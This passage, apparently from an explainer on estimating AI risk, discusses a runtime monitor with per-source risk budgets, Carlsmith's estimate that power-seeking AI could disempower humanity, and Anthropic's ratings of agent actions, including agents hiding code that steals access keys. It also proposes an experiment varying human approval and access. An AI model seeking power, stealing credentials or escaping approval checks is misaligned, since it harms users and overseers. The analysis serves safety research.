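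Multiplying a baseline by the increase from AI also fails for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. The modeller has to estimate the new number directly, without historical data.

A map of paths can be useful without any numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe and assigns no probabilities. Chin puts autonomy under a heading for who causes the harm, which may be people, AI or both. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Chin lists the hazard as a capable model and the cause as people, so this path doesn't need an autonomous system. A company could learn from such a map that an approval step won't help on that path.

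### CENTRY's risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI while it runs and estimates its risk continually. They define risk as expected harm, which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding the results. They then divide the total by source:

Risk ≈ risk from datasets + risk from hardware + risk from models

Each source of risk gets a budget. The monitor tracks what the AI receives and does, compares this with its predictions, and infers which source probably caused any difference. If a source goes over its budget, the monitor can restrict the data, the computing power or the model. A low risk from one source can't make up for a high one from another. If each source has a budget of 3, an AI with risks of 4, 1 and 1 exceeds the first budget, even though its total of 6 is below the combined budget of 9.

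CENTRY's sum has no term for autonomy or access. Banerjee and Raju say modellers could add human oversight and external tools, with extra terms for interactions. For now, an agent's tool settings appear only among the background details that the monitor may record to help it learn.

Adding sources is different from adding paths, because each path can lead to harm alone, but a dataset can't do anything without a model and a computer to run it. If a model can give dangerous advice only because its training data included certain laboratory manuals, removing either the manuals or the model would remove the whole risk. A sum has to split that risk between them somehow. Banerjee and Raju describe the split as a working approximation that absorbs interactions into the three parts. It may be good enough for deciding where to look first, but the size of one part doesn't show how much risk would disappear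 without it.

The cyber models avoid this problem by splitting increases on a logarithmic scale. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, damage rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The extra attackers account for one doubling, or one-third of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for two doublings, or two-thirds.

### Do long chains push estimates too low?

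Multiplying enough probabilities below 1 produces a small total, even if the event is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People split an event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and arrive at a total that is far too low. They may forget that success at the early stages makes the later ones more likely, hesitate to say 98% because 80% sounds more modest, or leave out other routes to the same result.

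A well-known estimate of AI risk has this form. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
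| Building versions that don't seek power is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five claims raises it to 12%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

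Splitting an event into stages doesn't lower its probability if the estimates are properly conditional. An event with a 40% chance can be split into two stages with about a 63% chance each, which still multiply to about 40%. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, so critics have to show that particular numbers are too low. Long chains can also overstate risk. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to stay in control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the risk of losing control is 74%.

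Even so, conditional estimates are hard to make, and an error shared across steps can compound quickly. If the true chance at each of the nine ransomware steps were a tenth higher than estimated (66% instead of 60%, for example), the chance of success would be 15% instead of 6.4%. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but an expert who overrates defences at one step will probably overrate them at the others.

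Murray and colleagues recognise that dividing an attack into finer steps can leave out possibilities that an expert would allow for when judging the attack as a whole. They therefore include only steps whose failure would stop the attack, and split a step only when this makes it easier to estimate. But for simplicity, they set the chance of success by unlisted routes to zero. In the three-path example, an unlisted path with a 0.03 chance of harm would raise the total from 0.069 to 0.097. Some risk would also remain even if the company removed autonomy, capability and access.

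Past attacks can be used to check the whole chain. With 200 attempts a year and a 6.4% success rate, each gang should succeed about 13 times a year. Murray and colleagues interpret police and industry data as showing three or four successes a year per person, or 30 to 40 for a gang of ten, which would mean the model's central values are too low. But some of their figures are for "affiliates", a word that can mean one criminal or a whole gang. If it meant gangs, the actual number would be three or four a year, and the model's 13 would be too high. Better records could settle this for ransomware, but Carlsmith's estimate can't be checked this way because there is no record of past AI takeovers.

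### A million actions, rated for risk and autonomy

Data on what agents do are beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its models. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong. The autonomy score measured how independently the agent seemed to be working, as opposed to following explicit instructions, which isn't quite the same as whether somebody approved each step.

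Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Most groups were low in risk, and few were high in both risk and autonomy:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

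Anthropic believes that many of the attempts to steal data were tests, and can't tell whether the trades really took place.

About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the two were unrelated, about 0.2% of actions, or some 2,200 in the sample, would be irreversible with nobody involved. Because of the covariance problem, the two percentages alone don't determine the true number, which could be anywhere from zero, if people were involved in every irreversible action, to about 8,000, if they were involved in none.

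The study also found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This suggests that agents get more freedom on tasks that need more skill, so autonomy and capability are probably correlated too.

Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. An assessor who recorded only the missing approvals would overstate how unsupervised these agents were.

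The study can't show which formula is right, because its risk scores are Claude's judgements of what could go wrong rather than counts of actual incidents. It also covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic approval became the default in Claude Code. Even if the most autonomous agents had caused the most harm, the reason might have been that they were doing the most dangerous jobs. Researchers would have to vary the factors experimentally to tell whether the autonomy or the job was responsible.

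### An experiment with eight combinations

Researchers could build a copy of a company's computer systems, fill it with fake records, and give agents ordinary office jobs. They would randomly vary whether a person must approve every sensitive action, whether the agent has wide or narrow permissions, and whether it runs on a stronger or weaker model, with each option used in half the runs. They would then count the harmful runs in each of the eight combinations to see how the three factors combine, much as researchers compared four groups to see how smoking and asbestos exposure combine to cause lung cancer.

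Suppose that 1% of runs are harmful with approval, narrow access and the weaker model. Removing approval alone raises this to 2%, widening access alone raises it to 3%, and using the stronger model alone raises it to 2%. These invented results lead to the following predictions:

| Changes | If the effects add | If the effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| No approval | 2% | 2% |
| Wide access | 3% | 3% |
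| Stronger model | 2% | 2% |
| No approval, stronger model | 3% | 4% |
| No approval, wide access | 4% | 6% |
| Wide access, stronger model | 4% | 6% |
| All three | 5% | 12% |

The first four rows are the same under both rules, so an experiment that changes one factor at a time can't distinguish the rules. The researchers should also record how each harm happened, because any harm that came from people following the agent's advice might not change with access, as in the three-path example. They should measure what the agents could reach at the end of each run as well as at the start.

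No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied approval, access and model together and reported the harm for every combination. The closest experiments changed one thing at a time. For example, Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands human approvers caught, and OpenAI, in its test after the break-in, changed an agent's instructions and surrounding software.

Harmful runs are rare, so it takes many runs to tell the two rules apart. With 1,000 runs per combination, the safest combination would produce only about ten harmful runs, and chance could easily make that six or fifteen. The multiplying rule's prediction for the last row, calculated from the first four rows alone, could then be anywhere from about 3% to 50%, so a result of 5% would fit both rules. With 10,000 runs per combination, the range narrows to roughly 8% to 19%, and a result of 5% would no longer fit the multiplying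 rule.

That makes 80,000 runs. This is a lot, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the single test that led to the break-in. Half the runs need a human approver, so the approvers would probably cost more than the computing. If 1,053 people shared that work, the number who took part in Anthropic's test, each would supervise about 38 runs.
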